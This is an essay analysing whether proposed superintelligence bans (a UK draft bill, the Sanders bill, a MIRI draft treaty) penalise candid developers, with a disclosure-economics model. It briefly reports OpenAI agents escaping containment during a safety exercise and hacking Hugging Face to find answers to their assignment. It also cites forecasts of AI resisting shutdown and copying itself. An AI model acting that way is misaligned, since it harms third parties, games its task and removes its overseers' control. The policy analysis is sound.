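# Do bans on intending to build superintelligence punish candor and reward quiet developers?

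## What an intent-based ban is, and the argument that it punishes candor

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. No company has announced such a system, but several leading developers have said they want to build one, and since 2025 campaigners and legislators have proposed laws to stop them. Some of these proposals would forbid the pursuit of superintelligence as well as the finished system. Such a ban is intent-based if liability depends wholly or partly on whether the developer intends to build superintelligence. What a company says publicly or writes in its own documents about its aims can then become evidence against it. Critics object that companies would say less while doing the same work. Defenders reply that authorities could act on a declared purpose before anyone has built a dangerous machine.

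The most widely signed call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched it on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), written for the Institute. The number of signatories later passed 50,000 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

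The signatories did not mention intent or specify how a legislature should write the prohibition. But a short context note beside their demand gives as a reason that many leading companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". In a January 2026 Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer who co-chairs the British parliament's all-party group on AI likewise called superintelligence "the explicit goal of major AI companies". The campaign for a ban therefore already relies on the companies' openness about what they want.

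Definitions of superintelligence vary. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the context note uses "essentially all", and the difference would matter in a criminal court. Usage has since become looser. In September 2026 President Trump announced at the United Nations that he was renaming AI "superintelligence", according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026).

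### Why the ban has to apply before the system exists

Supporters of a ban think regulators cannot wait for a defective superintelligence, as they can with most products, because the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, before they build the first superintelligence. At that level of capability, they write, people could not recover from a mistake. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a system built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown and copy itself, and nobody would control it. These forecasts are contested, but Scher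 and colleagues' case does not require certainty, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

The lawyer Katalina Hernández points out in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) that if a rule applies only once the catastrophe has happened, nobody will be left to enforce it. The legislature therefore has to pick an earlier point for the rule to apply, but nobody knows at what stage in the development of superintelligence the danger starts.

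The full 2025 version of *An International Agreement*, which contains a draft treaty, combines two triggers that apply before superintelligence exists. Article I commits each state not to "seek to develop" superintelligence, which is a test of intent. Because it is uncertain when further progress would produce superintelligence, the article also prohibits activities that "materially advance" toward it. This second prohibition needs a conduct-based trigger, a legal test of what a developer did or built. Scher and colleagues propose one based on computing power, which would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

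They acknowledge the drawbacks. Nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms make a model trained at any fixed scale more capable each year. They therefore set the limit low, at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. A limit that low covers many projects whose developers don't intend to build superintelligence, but a higher one might miss a project that could lead to it.

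A test of purpose looks attractive here because it could separate a laboratory trying to build superintelligence from one training a large model for medical research, even if both use the same machines. It looks more attractive still if the ban covers research, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want it to. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, argues that a single paper in 2017 started the whole boom in language models, and that another such breakthrough could make powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware, beyond the reach of inspectors. An idea on a whiteboard uses no measurable computing power, and often the main thing that marks it as work toward superintelligence is what the researcher hopes to do with it.

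### Purpose, recklessness and strict liability

Criminal lawyers usually separate what a person did from their state of mind at the time. Three standards for state of mind matter here.

A person acts with purpose when they are trying to bring about the forbidden result. Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious risk. Some laws require that the person knew of the risk, while others require only that a reasonable person would have seen it. Under strict liability, a person is liable for the act whatever they intended or knew. Hernández, who favours strict liability for AI, gives the example of US export control, under which supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence regardless of intent.

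Suppose a company starts a very large training run. Under a purpose rule, the prosecutor has to prove that the company was trying to build superintelligence, so a company that sincerely thought it was making a better programming assistant is not guilty, however careless it was. Under a recklessness rule, the company's aim doesn't matter. The prosecutor has to prove that there was a serious chance the run would produce superintelligence and, in the stricter versions, that the managers knew it. Under strict liability with a computing limit, the prosecutor only has to prove that the run exceeded the limit.

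A company's statements can hurt it under all three rules. Under a purpose rule, prosecutors can use what it said about its goals. Under a recklessness rule that requires awareness, they can use what it said about risk, since an engineer's memo warning that the next model may escape control is excellent proof that somebody knew. Discouraging such warnings may be worse for public safety than discouraging talk of goals. Under strict liability, the prosecutor can win without quoting the company, although investigators may still use its statements to decide where to look, and a judge may raise the penalty because of them.

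The dispute also depends on the difference between an element of an offence, which the prosecutor must prove to get a conviction, and the evidence used to prove it. In an ordinary purpose-based offence, the purpose is an element and a mission statement is one piece of evidence for it. A company that had the prohibited goal is guilty even if it never wrote the goal down. A company that claimed to be building superintelligence to impress investors, but was really building office software, is innocent, though it may have difficulty defending itself in court. If a legislature instead made the statement itself an element, a company that deleted the statement would have committed no offence, whatever it went on to build.

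### Where the idea of banning an aim comes from

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, posted in March 2024 by a blogger writing as TsviBT, was an early discussion of both versions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about human level in general, but TsviBT had in mind research aimed at making things "more capable in general than humanity", which is closer to superintelligence. TsviBT, who disclaimed any knowledge of policy, deliberately excluded chip export limits, inspections of computing clusters and tests of commercial systems, and asked what a ban on the research goal itself would look like. The post sketched three possibilities, which were to make it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one.

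The ban on job descriptions makes the statement an element of the offence, so an employer could comply by editing the advertisement and still hire the same person for the same work. A conspiracy offence is harder to evade this way, because the crime is the agreement, which people can make without publishing it.

Asked how anyone would define "trying to write an AGI", TsviBT replied that courts already judge states of mind, as when they decide whether a killer meant to kill. But the comparison with murder is imperfect. A murder trial starts from a death, and a prosecutor who cannot prove intent can often seek a manslaughter conviction instead. Someone prosecuting the pursuit of superintelligence would start from a building full of ordinary computers, and could charge a lesser offence only if the legislature had created one.

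In TsviBT's other comparison, which fits better, a company called Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc. hires nuclear scientists with the express goal of blowing up a city. Presumably the police would close it long before it smuggled any uranium, even if the staff protested that they were only doing mathematics. But this case is easy largely because the founders announce their intent in the company's name. TsviBT also worried about a harder case, in which a developer might gain "some plausible deniability" by describing a general-purpose AI scientist as a mere tool, good at thinking and bad at acting.

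TsviBT also thought that making the goal illegal would slow the work even if people could evade the law, because researchers like to think "publishable thoughts" and to feel that society approves of what they do. Critics of intent-based bans expect that researchers under this pressure would instead carry on and publish less.

By the end of 2025 a member of parliament had taken up the idea. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published by LabourList on 15 December, Sobel (2025) called for a British AI bill "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", with a regulator to monitor development and enforce the prohibition. The article describes superintelligence as the companies' "explicit end goal" and quotes an OpenAI blog post in which the company wrote that "we treat the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic". Sobel reasonably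 used that sentence as an argument for prohibition, but if pursuing superintelligence became a crime, a company lawyer would want to remove sentences like it.

In September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would penalise anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

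### The argument from candor

Candor here means openly and accurately stating one's aims, capabilities and risks, beyond what the law requires. The argument that an intent-based ban punishes candor has four premises.

1. Courts and regulators applying the ban give weight to stated aims.
2. Firms can change their words more cheaply than they can change their work.
3. When firms change their words, the public and regulators lose useful information.
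4. Firms that say less gain an advantage over rivals that are equally culpable.

Suppose two laboratories have the same computers, research programme and private ambition. The first publishes an essay explaining that it is building superintelligence and why this frightens it. The second, a quiet developer, advertises "advanced assistants". If the essay is the deciding evidence in court, the first laboratory is shut down and the second gains its customers. The first could have protected itself by scrubbing (removing the incriminating words from its documents while continuing the work) or by relabelling (giving the same programme a name that falls outside the legal wording). Hernández raises a similar worry when she predicts that the laboratories' in-house lawyers will "map the gray areas" of a badly drafted ban. She is referring to technical definitions, but lawyers can also easily reword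 a mission statement.

Each premise could be false. If the ban depended only on computing power or measured capabilities, a firm would gain little by hiding its goals. It may also be harder for a company to change how it describes its goals than critics suppose, since it has to tell its engineers what they are building, and a grand ambition helps it recruit them and raise money.

Regulators may lose little information if companies stop using the word "superintelligence", especially now that a president applies it to AI in general. But a cautious lawyer might also remove forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, or plans for controlling it, and that would be a much greater loss. The advantage to quiet firms is unfair only if the two laboratories are alike. If the second says less because it is attempting less, the legislature intended the different verdicts.

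A ban might also lead developers to hide their work entirely. Any effective ban could have that effect, even one that ignored intent, so this is not an objection to intent-based bans in particular.

### The case for using declared aims

Defenders argue that a declared purpose is the earliest evidence available, because a firm typically declares it when looking for investors and staff, before it has trained a model that an inspector could test. Little other evidence is as easy to gather. To verify a limit on computing, Scher and colleagues would have governments track the chip supply chain, monitor power consumption, gather intelligence and give inspectors continuing physical access to the machines, whereas a civil servant can read a company's website in a morning. Unlike a computing limit, a purpose also does not go out of date when algorithms improve.

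The evidence of intent is also plentiful. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that most of the laboratories are "on record" as trying to build superintelligence. Bourgon added that some avoid the word, but he thinks the goal is still explicit. Defenders of a ban would find it perverse for a law to tell courts to disregard such statements. Courts use what defendants have said about their plans in other serious cases, and few people complain that this is unfair to criminals who speak freely. If a ban did stop laboratories from stating this goal, defenders could count that as a success, because a laboratory that cannot state its goal will find it harder to hire people who share it.

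However, this evidence is easy to get only because firms volunteer it, and they could stop. Their statements from before a ban would stay on the record, but a prosecutor has to prove the purpose a firm had at the time of the offence. An essay from 2025 proves less about a project begun in 2030, particularly if the firm has announced a change of course in between. By then the case would rest mostly on internal documents, so it would depend on how much a few hundred engineers have to write down to work toward the same goal.

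## What the proposed bans say about purpose

How far a case has to rest on such documents depends on what the prosecutor must prove. A British bill, an American bill and a draft treaty, none of them law, are detailed enough to show this. All three mention purpose, but they also contain rules that apply regardless of what a developer is trying to do, and those rules would often settle a case without using a mission statement as evidence.

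### The British bill

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI draft the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel presented it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, meaning that it came from an individual MP, not the government. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons. Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, though that is a looser commitment than supporting the bill itself. In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that the government rejected the bill but was still considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

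The detailed offences are in ControlAI's own draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The definition of superintelligence in the bill as introduced, which Pinsent Masons quotes, matches the draft's except that "capabilities" has become "capability". Other clauses may have changed before the bill was introduced.

That definition, in section 3, covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a specialised hacking system might qualify if it were good enough, while a system that surpassed every human at mathematics and biology might not if it had no way of using those abilities against the authorities.

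The offence based on purpose, in section 7(1)(a), applies to people who intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, or to help somebody develop one. "Designed" could refer to what the people in charge had in mind, in which case a mission statement is direct evidence. It could also refer to what the work is suited to produce, and then an expert who has read the code may be a better witness than the chief executive.

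Section 7(2) removes some of this uncertainty by listing activities that automatically count as designed to help develop superintelligence. The list includes work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". The draft names four such skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. The list also includes work on a "precursor accelerant", and the only accelerant the draft names is automated AI research. A company can therefore commit the purpose offence without aiming to build superintelligence, for example by trying to build a better autonomous hacker.

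Under section 7(3), good motives are no defence. Criminal lawyers distinguish intention, which is what a person is trying to bring about, from motive, which is why they want it. A developer who hopes that superintelligence will cure cancer still intends to build it. The subsection also rules out the defences that the developer followed a voluntary safety code and that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Ruling out the second defence weakens one of the main advantages of a purpose test, which is that it could spare a laboratory doing medical research. If that laboratory decided to automate AI research to find drugs faster, its medical purpose would not protect it.

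### Automated research as a forbidden objective

A company's stated aims matter most under section 14, which makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant. Section 6 defines an accelerant as a "technological or scientific objective" that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible if achieved. Ministers would have to put automated AI research on the official list, and the draft describes it as "the objective of enabling AI systems acting with material autonomy" to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development. An activity cannot really fall within the description of an objective, so the natural reading is that the activity must be aimed at the objective. On that reading, the aim is an element of the offence, but that aim is technical and the prosecutor never has to mention superintelligence.

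OpenAI has published an aim very close to this. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it reported that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If section 14 were in force and the work took place in Britain, a prosecutor could use the document as strong evidence of purpose.

OpenAI's stated goal would still fall short of a confession, because it leaves open how much a person would approve. Under the draft, an AI system has material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved these before each material stage. A company could try to stay within the law by having an employee sign off on every stage, and the draft does not require the employee to think hard before signing. Section 5, on precursor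 skills, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but Section 6 has no such wording, which looks like an oversight.

Section 38 limits the offences to activities where a substantial part takes place in the United Kingdom, so they would not cover OpenAI's research in California. But a foreign parent company that directs a team in London would be liable for the team's work. A court deciding whether the parent directed the team could consider who set or approved the "technical objectives". A goal published at headquarters could also be evidence of that direction.

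### Recklessness and penalties

Section 7(1)(b) allows a conviction without proof of purpose. It applies to anyone who acts with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing superintelligence or of helping its development. Under section 8, the prosecutor must show that the risk was substantial and that the defendant failed to consider it properly, or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. The defendant need not have been aware of the risk, so a director who never considered it can be guilty.

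If the company's work has materially improved a precursor skill, section 8(2) has the court presume a substantial risk, which removes part of this burden. Such an improvement might not be difficult to show. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. The draft defines cyberattack capability as the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently. If a company's new model were plainly better at this than its last one, the prosecutor would need expert testimony about the two models but no evidence of the company's ambitions.

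Section 8(3) would also make it easier for a prosecutor to prove recklessness. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against improving the precursor skills, such as filtering the training data. If a company failed to take them and the failure was materially connected with the risk, the company would count as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Purpose and recklessness carry the same maximum penalties. Under section 17, an individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore be fined £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each day that the offence continued. The £18 million maximum would apply to firms with turnovers below £180 million, which might include a start-up with a great deal of computing power and almost no sales. The court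 would also have to order that the models, code and hardware involved be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. Section 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research.

Proof of purpose does not raise the maximum penalty, so a prosecutor with good evidence of recklessness has less reason to build the case around what the company said it wanted. Section 17 lists what a judge must consider in sentencing: the offender's role and seniority, any steps taken to reduce the risk, and cooperation with the authorities. The list does not include purpose.

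### The American bill

Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill, which did not yet have a number, on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight of AI.

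The main prohibition depends on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. An alternative definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By 23 September the wording had narrowed. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that under the bill text a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

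A developer that announced it had built human-level AI would have come close to admitting a violation under the definition in the summary, but the later definition requires more than matching humans.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If Schlangen is right, the bill may be far too broad, but it would give companies little reason to hide their goals, because prosecutors could test a product already on sale.

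Purpose matters to the proposed penalties. The sponsors' summary provides for up to 20 years in prison for any person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause, and for a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. In American criminal law, an attempt generally requires that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. A court could therefore convict a company that had not yet built anything prohibited, and the company's statements about its goals would be obvious evidence of its intent. The word "circumvent" might also cover a company that relabels its work. If internal messages showed that managers had renamed a project to keep it outside the ban, the new name could itself be evidence against them.

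The pause would stop most of the work at issue before any of this applied. Stan reports that it would cover AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, start at once, and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before starting development. Companies could then no longer protect themselves by saying nothing about what they were building, although they could still describe it in modest terms.

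### The draft treaty

The treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is even further from becoming law. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their plan depends on the United States and China leading it together, and at the United Nations in September Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, warns that its drafters are not policymakers and offer it only as an illustration.

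The undertaking in Article I binds states, so a company that sought to develop superintelligence would not itself break the treaty, but its government would have a duty to stop it under national law. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would be very hard to prove that any government or company was seeking to develop such AI.

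Article II avoids the difficulty with a presumption. If an AI project exceeds the limits on training without authorisation from the treaty's international agency, the parties must assume that its aim is superintelligence. The limits are 10²⁴ operations for a new training run and 10²³ for further training of an existing model. The presumption would apply even to a company that exceeded either limit to forecast the weather, unless the agency's council had approved an exemption by a two-thirds majority. The ban still refers to purpose, but inspectors would establish it by counting operations.

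The treaty's limit for a new training run is one-tenth of the threshold in the American bill, and some well-known models fall between the two, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A new training run of that size would violate the treaty but would not trigger the American pause.

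### Two laboratories doing the same work

Suppose two companies, each with research teams in London and San Francisco, are training the same kind of model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At both companies, AI agents choose many of the experiments, write the code for them and run them, and engineers read a summary afterwards. Both companies want to automate AI research completely. One, the open laboratory, has publicly adopted OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The other, the quiet laboratory, keeps its aim private and advertises productivity tools for engineers.

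Under the draft treaty, the published goal makes no difference. Both training runs are thirty times the limit, and if the agency has not authorised them, the parties must assume that both companies are trying to build superintelligence. The American pause would also stop both companies, because their runs are three times its limit.

The goal would matter more if American prosecutors wanted to go beyond the pause and charge the companies with attempting to build superintelligence, but it would not be enough to prove the charge. An automated AI researcher might be superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else, so prosecutors would need further evidence that the open laboratory was working toward a system that beats people in most domains. For the quiet laboratory, they would have to find all their evidence in internal documents and in the work itself.

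In Britain, the result depends on when the prosecutor acts. Once the agents are choosing experiments without prior approval, their activity logs are strong evidence of the section 14 offence against both companies, and the published goal adds little to the case. A jury would probably not believe that the quiet laboratory had spent two years building an automated researcher unintentionally.

Two years earlier, the agents are fixing bugs and people still choose the experiments. This work could be part of an ordinary programming product or a plan to automate research. Whether either company is committing an offence depends on its objective, and only the open laboratory has announced its objective. The quiet laboratory is equally guilty, but proving this would require its internal plans.

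The statement would also make other evidence easier to obtain. Under section 25 of the draft, ministers can send inspectors into a company that is not already under monitoring duties if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it is committing, or is about to commit, the section 7 or section 14 offence. Under section 26, they can suspend an activity if they reasonably believe that a breach is likely and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A published goal could help justify either step. The draft also requires major suppliers of computing power to record what each customer intends to use it for, but only "so far as is known to the provider", so the quiet laboratory's entry might be blank. The supplier would still have to report a customer it suspected of an offence.

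The companies' employees would also be in different positions. Section 22 makes an individual who takes part in a company's offence liable along with the company, unless they show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer at the open laboratory who had read the announcement could hardly show the second of these, while a junior engineer at the quiet laboratory who knew only about the productivity tools might be able to. So a company that publishes its goal also makes it harder for its staff to defend themselves, and some of them would surely ask it not to publish.

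Stated aims would matter more if the two companies did no large training run and instead looked for a better learning algorithm, never using more than 10²¹ operations at a time. That is far below the American threshold, and the treaty allows training on that scale without oversight, though it separately restricts some research. The British offences have no computing threshold, and Article I of the treaty forbids seeking superintelligence "by any means", so the researchers' aims could decide whether the work is lawful. The premise that authorities would give weight to stated aims therefore holds best for early and small-scale work. If a company is already training the largest models, these texts give authorities other ways to act.

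### What a company admits by saying "superintelligence"

If the open laboratory had gone further and announced that it was building superintelligence, that could have been less damaging in Britain than its narrower statement about automated research. "Superintelligence" usually refers to intellectual ability, while section 3 requires the power to overcome the authorities. The company could reply that it intended to build a scientific assistant that would remain under human control, and never anything with that power.

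The prosecutor could answer that Section 3 concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone expects it to. A system that far exceeded people at hacking, persuasion and planning could probably overcome the authorities if it tried, however obedient it was. But no such system exists, and the jury would need to hear from experts, who would disagree. For automated research, by contrast, the company's description already nearly matches the draft's wording.

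A company's use of the word "superintelligence" is stronger evidence of intent under the American bill, because the industry uses it to mean roughly what the bill describes, AI that is better than people in most domains. It is weaker evidence than it was, though, now that the president uses the word for AI in general. Intent is harder to prove under the treaty than in Britain, because a company may sincerely want to surpass human intelligence and be horrified at the thought of a machine able to destroy humanity, even if the treaty's drafters believe that the two would be the same machine.

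A company would therefore gain little protection under the British draft by deleting "superintelligence" from its website if its research plans still included "automated AI researcher", a phrase its engineers would find harder to do without.

### Candor about aims and candor about risk

A company can be candid about risk as well as about its aims, by publishing its test results or warning that a future model might escape control. The British draft treats these disclosures differently from statements about aims, because they are relevant mainly to whether the company was reckless.

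In deciding whether a company was reckless, the court must consider how foreseeable the risk was "given information available to the person", and any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". Statements by the heads of leading developers could count as evidence. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who estimated a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Warnings from staff could count as well. Fortune reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the American bill that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

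In the United States, Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call. That is a reasonable response to such an admission, but it also gives other executives a reason not to make one.

Silence about risk would protect a company less than silence about aims, at least under the British draft. Suppose the open laboratory tests its model for the ability to break into computer systems, publishes a sharp increase and continues training, while the quiet laboratory never runs the test. The open laboratory has disclosed a result that it failed to act on, but the quiet one may have failed to give the risk "due consideration", which is also enough for recklessness. Inspectors could demand access to the quiet laboratory's model under section 25 and run the test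 themselves. If they found a material improvement, the court would presume a substantial risk. The quiet laboratory still has an advantage, because somebody has to inspect it before that result exists. The draft also requires ministers to create self-reporting and whistleblowing schemes, which might reduce the open laboratory's disadvantage.

Plans for controlling a superintelligence fare worst. Section 8(4) lets a company cite precautions beyond those the law requires, unless it designed them to manage the risks from superintelligence "rather than to prevent" its development. The exclusion makes sense if nobody knows how to control such a system, because without it a company could excuse building one by hiring a safety team. But a company that published a detailed containment plan would give prosecutors evidence that it foresaw a superintelligence, and the plan could not count in its favour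 until sentencing.

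## A model of when firms stop stating their aims

Whether a company keeps publishing such plans, or says at all what it wants to build, depends partly on what it loses by staying silent. Economists have a well-known argument that silence hurts a company, but it doesn't hold when a statement can help convict the company that makes it.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that might hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not lie. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more, so a buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty. Likewise, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least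 seven". Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and suggested that similar games could describe regulatory decisions and courtroom battles. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable. This works only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when information is missing.

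The argument may help explain why AI companies talk about superintelligence. Investors who want to back the most ambitious company will probably take a vague mission statement as a sign of modest plans, so a company with ambitious plans has a reason to announce them.

Regulators enforcing an intent-based ban would find it hard to reason like Milgrom's buyer. Companies that were not pursuing superintelligence would have to prove it to avoid suspicion, so that the authorities could investigate the rest, and the absence of a purpose is hard to prove. Grossman's result does not cover a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can easily check what "best" means. A company's assurance that it isn't trying to build superintelligence is hardly easier to check. A criminal court also could not convict a company because its website was vague about its aims.

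Grossman also concedes that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and describes how the law can create such a cost. If the law requires sellers to disclose every important fact, a buyer who regrets a purchase can sue, claim that the seller hid something, and search the seller's records for evidence. Grossman expected sellers to protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, until their disclosures no longer revealed the quality of the product. An intent-based ban would instead lead companies to say too little, because the legal risk would come from what they state rather than what they omit.

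Firms may still disclose when doing so is costly, though. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) calls the belief that a cost guarantees silence common but incorrect. In its model, a manager compares what the market would pay for the firm after a disclosure, minus the cost of disclosing, with what it would pay if the manager said nothing. Every firm may still disclose if the cost never exceeds what the firm is worth, since investors would then treat a silent firm as worthless. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) also derives a maximum cost below which full disclosure can survive. How a ban affects candor therefore depends on the size of the legal cost relative to the benefit of speaking.

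### The speaking condition

Consider a company that is already pursuing superintelligence and has to decide only whether to say so. Let b be what it gains from the statement, for example through better recruits or cheaper capital. Let F be the penalty on conviction, p₀ the chance of conviction if the company says nothing, and p₁ the chance if it states its aim. If it speaks, it gains b and expects to lose p₁F. If it stays silent, it expects to lose p₀F. Speaking is worthwhile only if

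b > (p₁ − p₀)F.

The company runs some legal risk even if it doesn't state its aim, because an inspector, a former employee or its computing records might reveal that aim. The only legal risk that affects its decision to speak is the extra risk from speaking.

Suppose the company has a turnover of $50 billion and the fine is 10% of turnover, as in the British draft, so F is $5 billion. Its chance of conviction is 10% if it says nothing and 30% if it announces its aim. The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative, because conviction rates can't be measured for a law that does not exist. The announcement adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing $5 billion, so it costs $1 billion in expectation. This brings the open company's expected loss to $1.5 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for a quiet rival of the same size doing the same work.

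That $1 billion difference is the quiet developer's advantage before counting b. If the announcement brings in $1.2 billion through cheaper capital and better staff, the open company ends up $200 million ahead of its rival despite the legal risk. If it brings in only $300 million, a company that cares only about profit will delete the announcement and be no worse off than the rival. The ban would therefore put companies at a lasting disadvantage if they keep stating their aims when it does not pay, perhaps because their founders think the public has a right to know.

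The ban also deters less when companies can go quiet. Suppose continuing the work is worth $1 billion to a company before penalties, and stating the aim is worth another $300 million. If the company had to be open, it would gain $1.3 billion and expect to lose $1.5 billion, so it would stop. If it can go quiet, it gains $1 billion and expects to lose $0.5 billion, so it carries on. A legislature could stop it by tripling the fine, which would raise a silent company's expected loss to $1.5 billion. But that would also triple the extra expected loss from stating the aim, so any company that still found the work worth continuing would have more reason to hide its aim.

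### What outsiders and prosecutors lose

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can measure the lost information. Suppose 100 firms are pursuing superintelligence and 100 are not, so an outsider who knows nothing else gives each firm even odds of pursuing it. Before the ban, 80% of the firms pursuing superintelligence say so, and 10% of the others falsely claim to be pursuing it, perhaps to impress investors. After the ban, these shares fall to 10% and 5%.

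| Illustrative figures | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing firms that claim the aim | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other firms that claim the aim | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Chance that a firm claiming the aim is pursuing it | 80/90 = 0.89 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Chance that a silent firm is pursuing it | 20/110 = 0.18 | 90/185 = 0.49 |

The change in the last row probably matters more, because nearly all the firms are now silent. Before the ban, a regulator with few inspectors could reasonably leave silent firms until last. Afterwards, the regulator learns almost nothing from a firm's silence, since 0.49 is very close to the even odds the regulator started with. An outsider who judged the firms by their claims alone would misjudge 30 of them before the ban and 95 afterwards, compared with about 100 if they tossed a coin for each firm.

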